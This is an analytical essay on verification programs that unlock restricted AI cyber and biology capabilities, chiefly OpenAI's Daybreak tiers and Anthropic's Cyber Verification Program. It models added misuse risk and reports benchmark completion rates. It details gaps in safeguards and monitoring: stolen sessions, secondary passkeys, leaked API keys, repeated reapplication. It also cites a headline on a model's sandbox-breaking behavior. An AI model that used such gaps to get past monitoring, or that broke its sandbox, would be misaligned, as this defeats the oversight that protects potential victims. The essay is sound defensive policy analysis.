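Wybitul's boldest claim is that verification would leave no legitimate user worse off if developers required it only for questions that models already refuse. A virologist could either accept the refusal, as before, or get verified and receive an answer. Wybitul adds that "Safety need not be hurt", because developers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries.

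He is right about the users, but the claim about safety doesn't follow. The model refused everyone before the change, and afterwards it answers some people, a few of whom may be malicious.

Suppose that *N* malicious people seek the capability in a year. A share *a* of them apply, and each applicant has a chance *b* of approval, so the developer approves *N* × *a* × *b* of them on average. Another *S* malicious people reach approved accounts in some other way, such as theft or resale. Monitoring fails to stop a share *m* of everyone who gets in, and each person it fails to stop causes expected harm *h*. The risk that the program adds in a year is then

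added risk = (*N* × *a* × *b* + *S*) × *m* × *h*

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 malicious people could seek access each year, 10% of them apply, and the developer approves 2% of those applicants, so two get in. If nobody reaches an account another way and monitoring misses half of the misuse, an average of one misuser a year goes unstopped. Even though the program keeps out 998 of the 1,000 people, the chance of at least one unstopped misuser in any given year is about 63%.

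| Change to the example | Malicious people with access | Unstopped misusers per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Approval rate falls to 1% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two people reach accounts another way | 4 | 2 |
| The same two, but no malicious applicant gets approval | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring misses only 0.6% of misusers | 2 | 0.012 |

A developer could try to measure *b* by sending in undercover applicants. That measurement alone would not be enough, because stricter checks can move people from one part of the formula to another. The 900 people who never applied still want the capability. If two of them buy or steal access, the added risk doubles, and even perfect vetting would only return it to its original level.

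Monitoring makes the biggest difference in the table. The 0.6% miss rate comes from Redwood Research's bioterrorism example, which assumes a 5% chance of catching each of 100 requests. At that rate, the program would have one unstopped misuser about every 84 years. But approved scientists routinely ask about dangerous biology, which makes a malicious request harder to pick out. If the chance of catching each request fell to 0.5%, monitoring would miss about 61% of misusers. To prepare for many people trying at once, Redwood Research suggests that the developer shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable if the authorities have more than three open investigations into bioweapon attempts that used the model.

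The harm from one misuser a year depends on *h*. Redwood suggests that a developer could keep cybercrime damage below $100 million by preventing more than 100,000 criminal requests, or about $1,000 of damage per request. At that rate, a misuser who made 1,000 requests would do about $1 million of damage, which is serious but could plausibly be offset by better defenses elsewhere. A single successful biological attack, however, could kill a very large number of people. People who pass verification may also be more dangerous than average, because somebody with a genuine biosafety certificate knows how to handle pathogens. *BioTIER*'s policy of keeping the worst content locked even for verified users makes sense here because it limits *h*.

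Wybitul could reply that the formula exaggerates the added risk, because some of the malicious people whom the developer approves would have found a jailbreak anyway. The program adds only the harm they could not have done before. A verified route for professionals could also let the developer refuse more firmly everywhere else, because a virologist who was wrongly refused could still get an answer through that route. Both points are reasonable, and together they could make the added risk very small. The developer would still have to show that it is small, or that the benefits are worth it, and not assume that strict checks make it zero.

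### Restricting answers that used to be open

The other half of Wybitul's proposal could reduce risk. The developer would require verification before giving answers that the model currently gives to everyone, including answers to the ordinary-looking questions that an attacker can split a harmful task into. Wybitul admits that even if the system works perfectly, it burdens legitimate users, who have to get verified for answers they could already get. He thinks the trade-off is already worthwhile in pathogen biology.

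If the same 1,000 malicious people can all put these questions to the model freely, and monitoring misses half of them, 500 misuse the answers without being stopped. If the developer requires the same checks as before, only one does. The restriction seems to stop 499 people, far more than the one misuser added by unlocking the capability.

But most of the 499 may go elsewhere. If 99% of them can get equally good answers from another model or a textbook, the restriction stops only about five people. That offsets the unlocking if the unlocked capability does less than about five times as much harm per person as the previously open answers. If 99.9% can go elsewhere, the restriction stops an average of half a person a year. It would then offset the unlocking only if the unlocked capability were less than half as harmful as the previously open answers, which is unlikely because the developer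 had been refusing it to everyone as too dangerous.

The restriction helps most when attackers rely on the open answers and can't easily replace them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports inconsistent customer verification among the companies that host models and leakage through open-weight models, which suggests that replacement is often possible. If the unlocked capability is just as easy to find elsewhere, unlocking it also adds less risk for the restriction to offset.

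Developers can also adopt only the half of the proposal that pleases customers, by unlocking refused answers for verified users without restricting open ones. Restricting open answers annoys customers, and Wybitul expects that in many fields the default may be to leave open content as it is, because that is most useful to them. A developer that makes this choice takes on the added risk of unlocking without any reduction in risk to offset it.

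## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and the protection of approved accounts

OpenAI unlocks cybersecurity capabilities for approved accounts through Trusted Access for Cyber. It has changed the program's tiers and checks several times as its models have become better at hacking. Many of the newer rules cover what happens to an account after approval.

### From one identity document to several tiers

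In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organizations that used its models through the API, which lets customers' own software send requests to a model. An organization needed a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers were intentionally breaking its usage policies.

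The 90-day rule is mainly useful for enforcing bans. The novice in the invented ban example, who needed 20 replacement accounts, would wait 1,800 days, or almost five years, if he could use only his own passport. The rule does not prevent him from using other people's documents, which would be much faster. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" and told IT Brew that criminals could hijack the credential of a machine as it logged in. She wanted companies to look for abnormal behavior in each account as well.

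By December 2025, OpenAI was planning a system in which only known groups could use its latest models for security work. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which competitors break into practice systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later. OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model might help with complex intrusions or produce working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

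Trusted Access for Cyber opened in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals, and OpenAI invited a small number of organizations to use more permissive models. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it expected other developers, including makers of open-weight models, to offer similar capabilities soon, so it wanted defenders to have OpenAI's first.

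OpenAI added more tiers in April as it expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyze compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the first participants.

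OpenAI's April announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), also explains how the company wants to choose who gets access. OpenAI does not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it prefers objective criteria, such as identity checks, and wants to automate them over time. This is fairer to an unknown researcher than relying on whether OpenAI's employees know of her, but an objective rule about her identity is much easier to write than one about her intentions.

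OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example of what each level of access would do. The user first asked for a program that exploited a known flaw. The default version of GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for approved customers wrote the program and tested it. The user then asked to run the attack against a live website. The version for approved customers refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, went ahead. The printed request contained no proof that the user had permission to attack the website, so GPT-5.5-Cyber relied on OpenAI having chosen the right customer.

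### Who qualifies for Blue and Red

In August 2026, OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak is OpenAI's wider collection of cybersecurity tools, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates to May. Many defenders had complained that leading models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

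Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. They must be at least 18, live in a supported region and have a paid plan. The identity company Persona handles the verification, which includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks and other trust signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

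Organizations can apply for either tier by filling in a form about their security work and then completing what OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* calls a Know Your Business check, also through Persona. OpenAI then does its own review, which considers the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A company needs separate approval for Red and can't get it simply by signing a large contract.

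OpenAI checks the organization but leaves much of the choice of individual users to the organization's administrators, who decide which employees and software projects get access. The reduced refusals stay off until an administrator turns them on. A careful company might enable five people on its security team, but a careless one could enable far more, and OpenAI would know much less about each of them than about an individual Blue applicant.

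By late November 2026, the tiers unlocked the following models, according to OpenAI's overview of the program.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users in a Red-approved organization | Fewer refusals |
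| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after another approval |

A Blue customer gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from Astra, which is more dangerous. OpenAI has said it is working to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes some researchers' complaint that Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the protections removed.

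The difference between Blue and Red can be very large. In August, OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as requests to bypass a login or to combine several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports these completion rates:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
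| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's training still makes it refuse nearly all of these requests. The test doesn't cover the more ordinary work Blue is meant for, such as analyzing malware or checking that a fix works, so 2.0% probably understates Blue's value to defenders. But a Red account would be far more useful than a Blue one to an attacker who wants help with an advanced intrusion.

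### What the program adds to the safety argument

Trusted access plays a small role in OpenAI's argument for general models and a much larger one for permissive models. In April, the company wrote that its current safeguards reduced cyber risk enough to deploy its general models broadly. The main safeguards it had described were trained refusals and classifiers, which apply to everyone. If these work as well as OpenAI believes, closing the program would not make the general models more dangerous, though defenders would face more refusals.

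OpenAI wrote that it needs tighter deployment and "appropriate controls" for models that it has trained to be more permissive. Refusals can provide little protection when a model completes 95% of advanced requests, so most of the protection has to come from choosing customers well, keeping other people out of their accounts and noticing misuse.

OpenAI states the claim most carefully in its application form for organizations. It does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, but it expects them, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk considerably and so let more defenders use higher-risk capabilities. OpenAI is accepting some misuse in exchange for better defense, which is a more modest position than Wybitul's claim that safety need not be hurt. Unlike the Clymer safety case, the form sets no level that the remaining risk has to stay below.

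That trade may well be worth making, but judging it requires evidence about both sides. On the benefits, the August announcement describes two unknown flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system. OpenAI's own researchers ran that work, so these impressive results show that the model can help defenders, but they don't show how much good comes from giving outsiders access. A customer's testimony is more relevant. The technology chief of the security company SpecterOps said the model had needed less than a day for work that earlier models had failed to do over several weeks of on-and-off attempts.

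The announcement lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations as measures against the risks, but it gives no error rate for any of them. It reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber answers 95.0% of the test requests, but not what share of malicious applicants OpenAI approves or how long a stolen account stays in use. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards. Such an evaluation could show how much damage someone might do by misusing the model, but a different test would be needed to measure how easily they could get an account.

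OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. In September 2026, in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI (2026) called Astra its first model to reach Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that during testing, Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary account to full control.

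OpenAI nevertheless released Astra broadly. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch OpenAI blocked advanced uses such as creating exploits and planned to let trusted Daybreak users do more later. The initial release therefore depended mainly on safeguards that applied to everybody. Because Red customers now get fewer refusals from a model that OpenAI rates as Critical, the argument that misuse risk is low also depends on customer checks.

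### What customers promise

Organizations that apply accept terms limiting use of the program to legitimate, defensive and authorized security work by their own staff. They can't share approved credentials with outsiders, and they need OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the capabilities. Under OpenAI's overview, they also can't build the unlocked models into a product for customers, because those customers would not have been checked.

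The terms also require organizations to help with monitoring. An organization must tell OpenAI at once if it suspects somebody has used its credentials without permission, or its staff have used them for an unapproved purpose. It must also report material changes to the information in its application. OpenAI may later ask for more documents, add conditions or suspend access without a refund.

A customer is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials, and it must cover OpenAI's liability to third parties when anyone uses them in breach of the terms. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. This gives an established security company with a lot to lose a strong reason to guard its accounts, but it will do little to deter a thief, who never agreed to the terms, or a shell company with no assets.

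### Why an identity check does not protect a login

Joanna, the hypothetical penetration tester, applies for Blue as an individual. After she passes the identity check, someone else could still log in to her account.

1. She shows her ID and passes the other checks. OpenAI now has good evidence that a real person called Joanna controls the account on that day.

2. OpenAI records the approval on the account. From then on, its systems can look up whether the account has access without looking at Joanna's ID again.

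3. A month later, somebody logs in. The system compares the credential that this person presents with the one registered to the account.

4. The credential matches, so the person gets the account's permissions, including the reduced refusals.

The first step links Joanna to the account, and the third links a credential to it, but neither shows that the person using the account in the second month is Joanna. A thief who has her credential benefits from her genuine passport and good reputation, because OpenAI has already decided to trust the account. A more rigorous ID check in the first step would not stop him.

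### What a hardware key prevents

OpenAI tightened its login rules in stages. In April 2026 it introduced Advanced Account Security, an optional setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use it from June 1. In August, OpenAI announced that every individual in Daybreak would need a hardware security key from September 1. A later OpenAI help page gives existing individual users until October 1.

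A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key stays with the user, and OpenAI stores the public one. When the user logs in, OpenAI's server sends a new random number, the user's device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. The signature works only for that login and for OpenAI's real web address. If the user lands on a convincing fake site, they have no password to type, and the site can't get a signature that would work on the real one.

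Many passkeys can be copied between a user's devices through a password manager or cloud account. OpenAI therefore requires at least one passkey that can't be copied off a physical security key, and it checks the key's model at registration. Advanced Account Security also turns off account recovery by email and text message, so somebody who takes over a user's email can't use it to reset their login.

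Attackers often take over accounts by persuading support workers to give them control, as Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) points out. The setting prevents this because OpenAI's support staff can't reset the login of anyone who uses it. A user who has lost her keys must enter a recovery key and wait 48 hours. If she loses the recovery keys too, she may lose the account for good. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* also points to the cost of buying, managing and replacing the keys, and notes that some don't fit every mobile device.

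These are strong protections against phishing and stolen passwords. They leave several other ways to use an approved account.

OpenAI requires one qualifying hardware key, but users can keep other passkeys for signing in, including ones stored on a phone or in a password manager. An attacker who gets into the place where a user stores another passkey may not need the hardware key. Requiring two hardware keys and allowing no other sign-in method would prevent this, but it would cost users more.

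**Stolen sessions.** After Joanna logs in, her browser receives a session token so she doesn't have to touch the key for every request. Anyone who copies the token can act as Joanna until the session ends. Advanced Account Security shortens sessions, which gives a thief less time. It also sends login alerts, but copying an open session doesn't involve logging in, so it might not trigger one.

**A compromised computer.** Malicious software on Joanna's laptop can wait until she logs in and then use her open session from her own machine. The key works correctly but doesn't prevent this, because Joanna herself logged in. Ending the session sooner helps only until she logs in again.

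An organization's software often identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that it sends with each request. The software can use this string without anyone touching a hardware key. OpenAI ties API keys to approved projects, so a key from an employee's unrelated project can't reach the unlocked models. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from an approved list of network addresses by default. This makes a stolen key much less useful unless the thief can also work from inside the customer's network.

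**Willing sharing.** Joanna can still hand her key to a friend or log in for him.

Organizations follow different login rules. In May, OpenAI let them attest that their single sign-on, a company login that opens many services, resisted phishing. By November, it required Red organizations to use and enforce single sign-on. A company can then cut off a departing employee by closing one login, but a thief who gets into its login system may reach the unlocked models as well as the company's other services.

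### When stolen accounts outnumber false approvals

Even at a low takeover rate, stolen accounts can outnumber accounts approved by mistake. In an invented example, a program has 10,000 approved accounts and attackers take over 0.1% of them in a year, which gives ten stolen accounts. Another 500 people apply under false pretences, and the checks wrongly approve 1% of them, which gives five. Two-thirds of the 15 misusers never had to get past the identity check.

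Halving the error rate of the application process would remove an average of 2.5 misusers a year, while halving the takeover rate would remove five. Stolen accounts are part of *S* in the formula for added risk, which better vetting of applicants cannot reduce.

Takeovers also make up a larger share of the problem as a program accumulates accounts, because they depend on how many approved accounts already exist, while false approvals depend on how many people apply each year. If the program grows to 50,000 accounts and still gets 500 fraudulent applicants a year, it will have 50 stolen accounts and five false approvals. A developer that tests and reports on only its application process would then cover about 9% of these cases.

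Each employee a company gives access to is another person whose account an attacker might steal. If a company enables 300 people and each has a 0.1% chance of losing control of their account in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. Enabling only the 30 who need access would lower that to about 3%, so administrators have a good reason to leave it off by default.

The real takeover rate could be higher or lower than 0.1%. Hardware keys should make Daybreak accounts harder to steal than ordinary ones, but attackers also have more reason to target them. The participant terms require organizations to report suspected unauthorized use, so OpenAI should be able to count the takeovers that organizations notice. That count would be a minimum, since a thief who copies a session and uses it quietly may never be noticed.

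### One-time approval, renewal and continuous vetting

A developer has three main ways to decide how long an approval lasts, and each leads to different mistakes. The same program of 10,000 accounts, with ten takeovers a year, illustrates them.

With one-time approval, the developer checks a customer at the start and never again. Honest customers like this because they don't risk failing a later check. But if nobody notices account thefts, the program will have about 30 stolen accounts after three years. It will also keep every customer it approved by mistake.

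Yearly renewal requires customers to pass the checks again. If renewal always removed the thief, a thief would keep a stolen account for about six months on average, and about five stolen accounts would be in use at any time. Renewing every three months would reduce the number in use to one or two, but would require 40,000 checks a year. If 1% of honest customers fail each check because of an expired document or a bad photograph, yearly renewal would wrongly reject about 100 of them a year, and quarterly renewal about 400.

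Renewal is also less effective than you would expect from these numbers. If a thief locks Joanna out, she will probably complain long before her renewal is due. If he copies her session without her noticing, she will pass the passport check and renew the account for both of them. Renewal removes him only if the developer also ends every open session and replaces any API keys.

Continuous vetting means checking accounts for signs of misuse between these dates. An account might suddenly send many more requests, connect from an unfamiliar place or start attacking systems unrelated to the customer's stated work. These checks can catch a thief within hours, as well as a customer who shares the account or later decides to misuse it. Misuse is difficult to identify because it is rare and honest security work often looks suspicious.

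Suppose that monitoring eventually flags eight of the ten stolen accounts, and that it also flags 0.5% of honest accounts each month. It would then raise about 600 false alarms a year, and only about 1.3% of flagged accounts would be stolen. Closing every flagged account would shut out roughly 75 honest customers for each thief. The developer could instead ask a flagged user to touch the hardware key again. This would take an honest user a few seconds and would stop many thieves who have only a copied session. It would not stop a friend who has borrowed Joanna's key, so some cases would still need a human reviewer.

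Monitoring also requires information about how customers use the models. Some companies use Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit such arrangements for permissive models, and that it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request when customers reach its models through another company's platform. In August, it made both tiers available through Amazon's cloud service (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Customers there still need OpenAI's approval, but that approval doesn't give OpenAI information about how they later use the models.

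OpenAI combines parts of all three approaches. It keeps checking security settings after approval. An individual who turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key can lose access and then has to verify their identity again. For GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, the company added more monitoring and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behavior, according to the CyberScoop report that The Vanguard USA relays.

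OpenAI has also revoked approvals because of its own mistake, a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply under the current rules. The notice doesn't give the number of accounts or describe the fault, so it doesn't reveal whether anyone malicious got in. Some of these owners may have done everything OpenAI asked, and they had no guarantee of regaining access. Support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. This makes it harder for an impostor to persuade them to grant access, but a wrongly rejected defender can do little except try again.

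## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and its three levels of access

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals access to Claude models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic publishes a detailed list of what applicants must provide, so readers can see which part of a safety argument each requirement supports.

### From two programs to three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programs. Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models for cybersecurity. The original Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access, which reduced the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, customers could apply to unlock dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not activities that are almost always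 malicious, such as writing ransomware.

Anthropic merged the two programs on October 6. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work to limit what malicious users can do, but that defenders also need the strongest capabilities.

In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved customers. The two share an underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos has weaker safeguards. When Fable blocks a risky cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

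Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with equally robust safeguards. If that is right, fewer honest users will need the program, and attackers will have fewer approved accounts to steal.

### What each tier unlocks

In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, described three tiers.

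| Tier | Who may apply | Work unlocked | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit for organizations; individual approval covers one person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, development of exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
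| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

An organization that applies for one of the higher tiers but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application.

At every level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule will not catch people who hide their intent. Approval does not change the safeguards in other fields, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with biology.

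Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

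With Red Team access, the model achieved 68%, practically the same as the 67.6% it achieved with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The result without safeguards represents Specialized Access. The two tiers must differ on other tasks, because Red Team customers still face real-time blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware. But for operations like those in this benchmark, a Red Team account is as useful as a Specialized one, and Anthropic allows three times as many users on it after a lighter review.

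Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. That conclusion is reasonable for Defense Access, where the safeguards still stop most of these operations. The 46 blocks would also give Anthropic's monitors something to investigate. A malicious Red Team customer would trigger no blocks on the same tasks, so any confidence about that tier has to come from how Anthropic chooses customers and from other ways of detecting misuse.

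### What each requirement supports

Anthropic's requirements support four of the five claims behind an unlocked capability.

| Requirement | Claim it supports | How Anthropic knows |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID, live selfie, business registration | The identity is real | Its contractor Persona handles the check |
| Certifications, vulnerability credits, test reports | The customer will not misuse the capability | It reviews the evidence |
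| Background checks on staff | The customer will not misuse the capability | The customer attests to them |
| Phishing-resistant login, controlled devices, outbound network controls | The account stays in approved hands | The customer attests to them |
| Short-lived API keys, or none | The account stays in approved hands | The customer attests, and Anthropic's Console restricts keys |
| Seat limits | The account stays in approved hands | The Console counts users |
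| Data retention | Someone notices misuse in time | It can examine stored activity, unless the customer is exempt |

None of these requirements can support the remaining claim, that nobody can get the same capability without being checked, because that depends on what other developers offer and how well Fable's own safeguards work.

### Evidence of identity and purpose

The identity check is much the same as OpenAI's and uses the same company, Persona. It requires a physical government ID, not a photocopy or digital ID, and may include a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone applying on behalf of an organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

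These documents show that a person and a company both exist, but they don't prove that the person represents the company. An impostor could show his own genuine passport and claim to act for somebody else's company. Anthropic therefore tells organizations to apply from an account with the company's email domain if possible, and requires an owner or administrator of the account to submit the application.

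Applicants for Defense Access otherwise only have to describe their security work, attest to some login controls and accept the terms. At launch, Help Net Security described eligible individuals as researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but the December guide doesn't list such a record among what they must prepare. The evidence of an applicant's purpose at this level can therefore be largely their own description.

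Defense Access is also meant for many companies outside the security industry. Interact Software, which makes internal websites for other businesses, announced in *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) that it had joined this tier to look for flaws in its own products, which it tests without using customer data. Announcements like this may reassure customers, but attackers can also learn from them which companies have accounts worth stealing.

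Red Team Access requires much more. Joanna, the invented penetration tester, can't apply for it as an individual, so her small firm would have to. An established firm needs only one strong credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for a published vulnerability or a recognized testing accreditation. If Joanna's firm has none, it needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
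- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A company applying for its own red team must show that it runs a serious security program, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also name the team and its lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide certifications, public research or a redacted test report. Government teams face similar rules. If a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm must apply instead.

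Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These checks make it harder to invent a testing firm quickly. But the documents mostly show that an applicant does real security work, and a skilled but dishonest tester could show that too.

For Specialized Access, an organization must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough by itself. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, but Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for the models they already use. For them, the argument that misuse risk is low depends on how well Anthropic originally chose them.

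### Refusals and second attempts

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gave reasons for refusing an organization that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic considers the risk that a customer's capabilities could be diverted or that somebody could compel the customer to hand over access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Passport checks could not address these risks, because an honest company may have to obey a government that Anthropic would never approve.

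Decisions about who gets access give AI companies considerable power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competition in cybersecurity used to depend largely on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. A firm that is wrongly rejected may lose work to an approved competitor.

Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake under the earlier program and offered an appeal form. Rejected applicants can now reapply after seven days. This helps an honest firm that uploaded the wrong certificate, but it also gives impostors more chances. With two days for each review and seven days between attempts, someone could apply for Defense Access about 40 times a year. If each application had an independent 1% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of getting in at least once would be 33%.

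Real attempts wouldn't be independent if Anthropic compared each application with earlier ones from the same person or company. The passport and registration number make that fairly easy, unless the applicant uses a new identity each time.

### Keeping access inside the approved team

The program relies on customers' own attestations for most of its security controls. Organizations applying for Red Team Access attest that they use phishing-resistant login, accounts on their own domain, devices they control, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection. If a customer lies, the attestation gives Anthropic a reason to remove them, but it does not stop a thief from taking advantage of the missing control.

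Anthropic can enforce the rules on API keys more directly. Until December 15, 2026, the Console, its website for managing API access, accepts Defense Access customers' keys only if they expire within seven days. From that date, these customers must stop using API keys and adopt phishing-resistant login. The Console already requires Red Team and Specialized customers to turn keys off, although the attestation for those tiers still mentions replacing keys every seven days.

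If a thief is equally likely to steal the key at any point in its seven-day life, he can use it for three and a half days on average, which is still plenty of time for an attack. In *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), Anthropic encourages customers to switch from fixed keys to Workload Identity Federation, which uses short-lived credentials with limited permissions. The customer's own identity system verifies the identity of the software that needs access. A copied credential soon stops working, but an attacker who controls the customer's computer may be able to request new ones.

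The seat limits reduce the number of people an attacker could target. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year (an invented figure), a company with 75 approved users has about a 7% chance of at least one takeover that year, and a company with 25 has about a 2.5% chance.

In the two higher tiers, a company can add only people on the team named in its application. Every administrator counts toward the user limit, and if the company exceeds it, all of its Console workspaces lose access until it removes someone. Defense Access can be much looser, since on Anthropic's Team plan it applies automatically to every user in the organization, whether or not they work in security.

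### Serving clients

Ordinary approval covers an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent bug bounty work. Joanna's firm makes its money by testing other people's systems, so after joining the program it needs separate approval for each service it sells.

The firm would probably apply as a managed service. Its staff would use Claude to test a client's systems, then review the results and deliver a finished report. The client could not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week, and a named company officer has to sign off. Anthropic can remove a firm from the program for serving clients without approval.

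A company can also apply to sell a constrained product, such as a scanner that uses Claude in the background. Customers can use the scanner but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not accepting applications for these products in late October, but by December it was accepting them for Defense Access, provided that data retention is on. It still doesn't accept products that let customers prompt the model freely.

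Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains these distinctions. The company considers direct access riskiest because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. A product that let its users prompt the model freely would be close to reselling access to it.

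Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its own products. Customers on its Enterprise plan don't need to join the verification program to use Mythos through Claude Security, which scans code and suggests fixes. They receive findings but can't ask Mythos to build an attack. A list of flaws in somebody else's software could still help an attacker, so the safety of this route also depends on customers scanning only code they own.

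### Why monitoring conflicts with zero data retention

Many businesses, especially regulated ones, want zero data retention. Without retained data, automated filters can still stop an obviously harmful request, but they can't compare a request with what the same customer asked last week.

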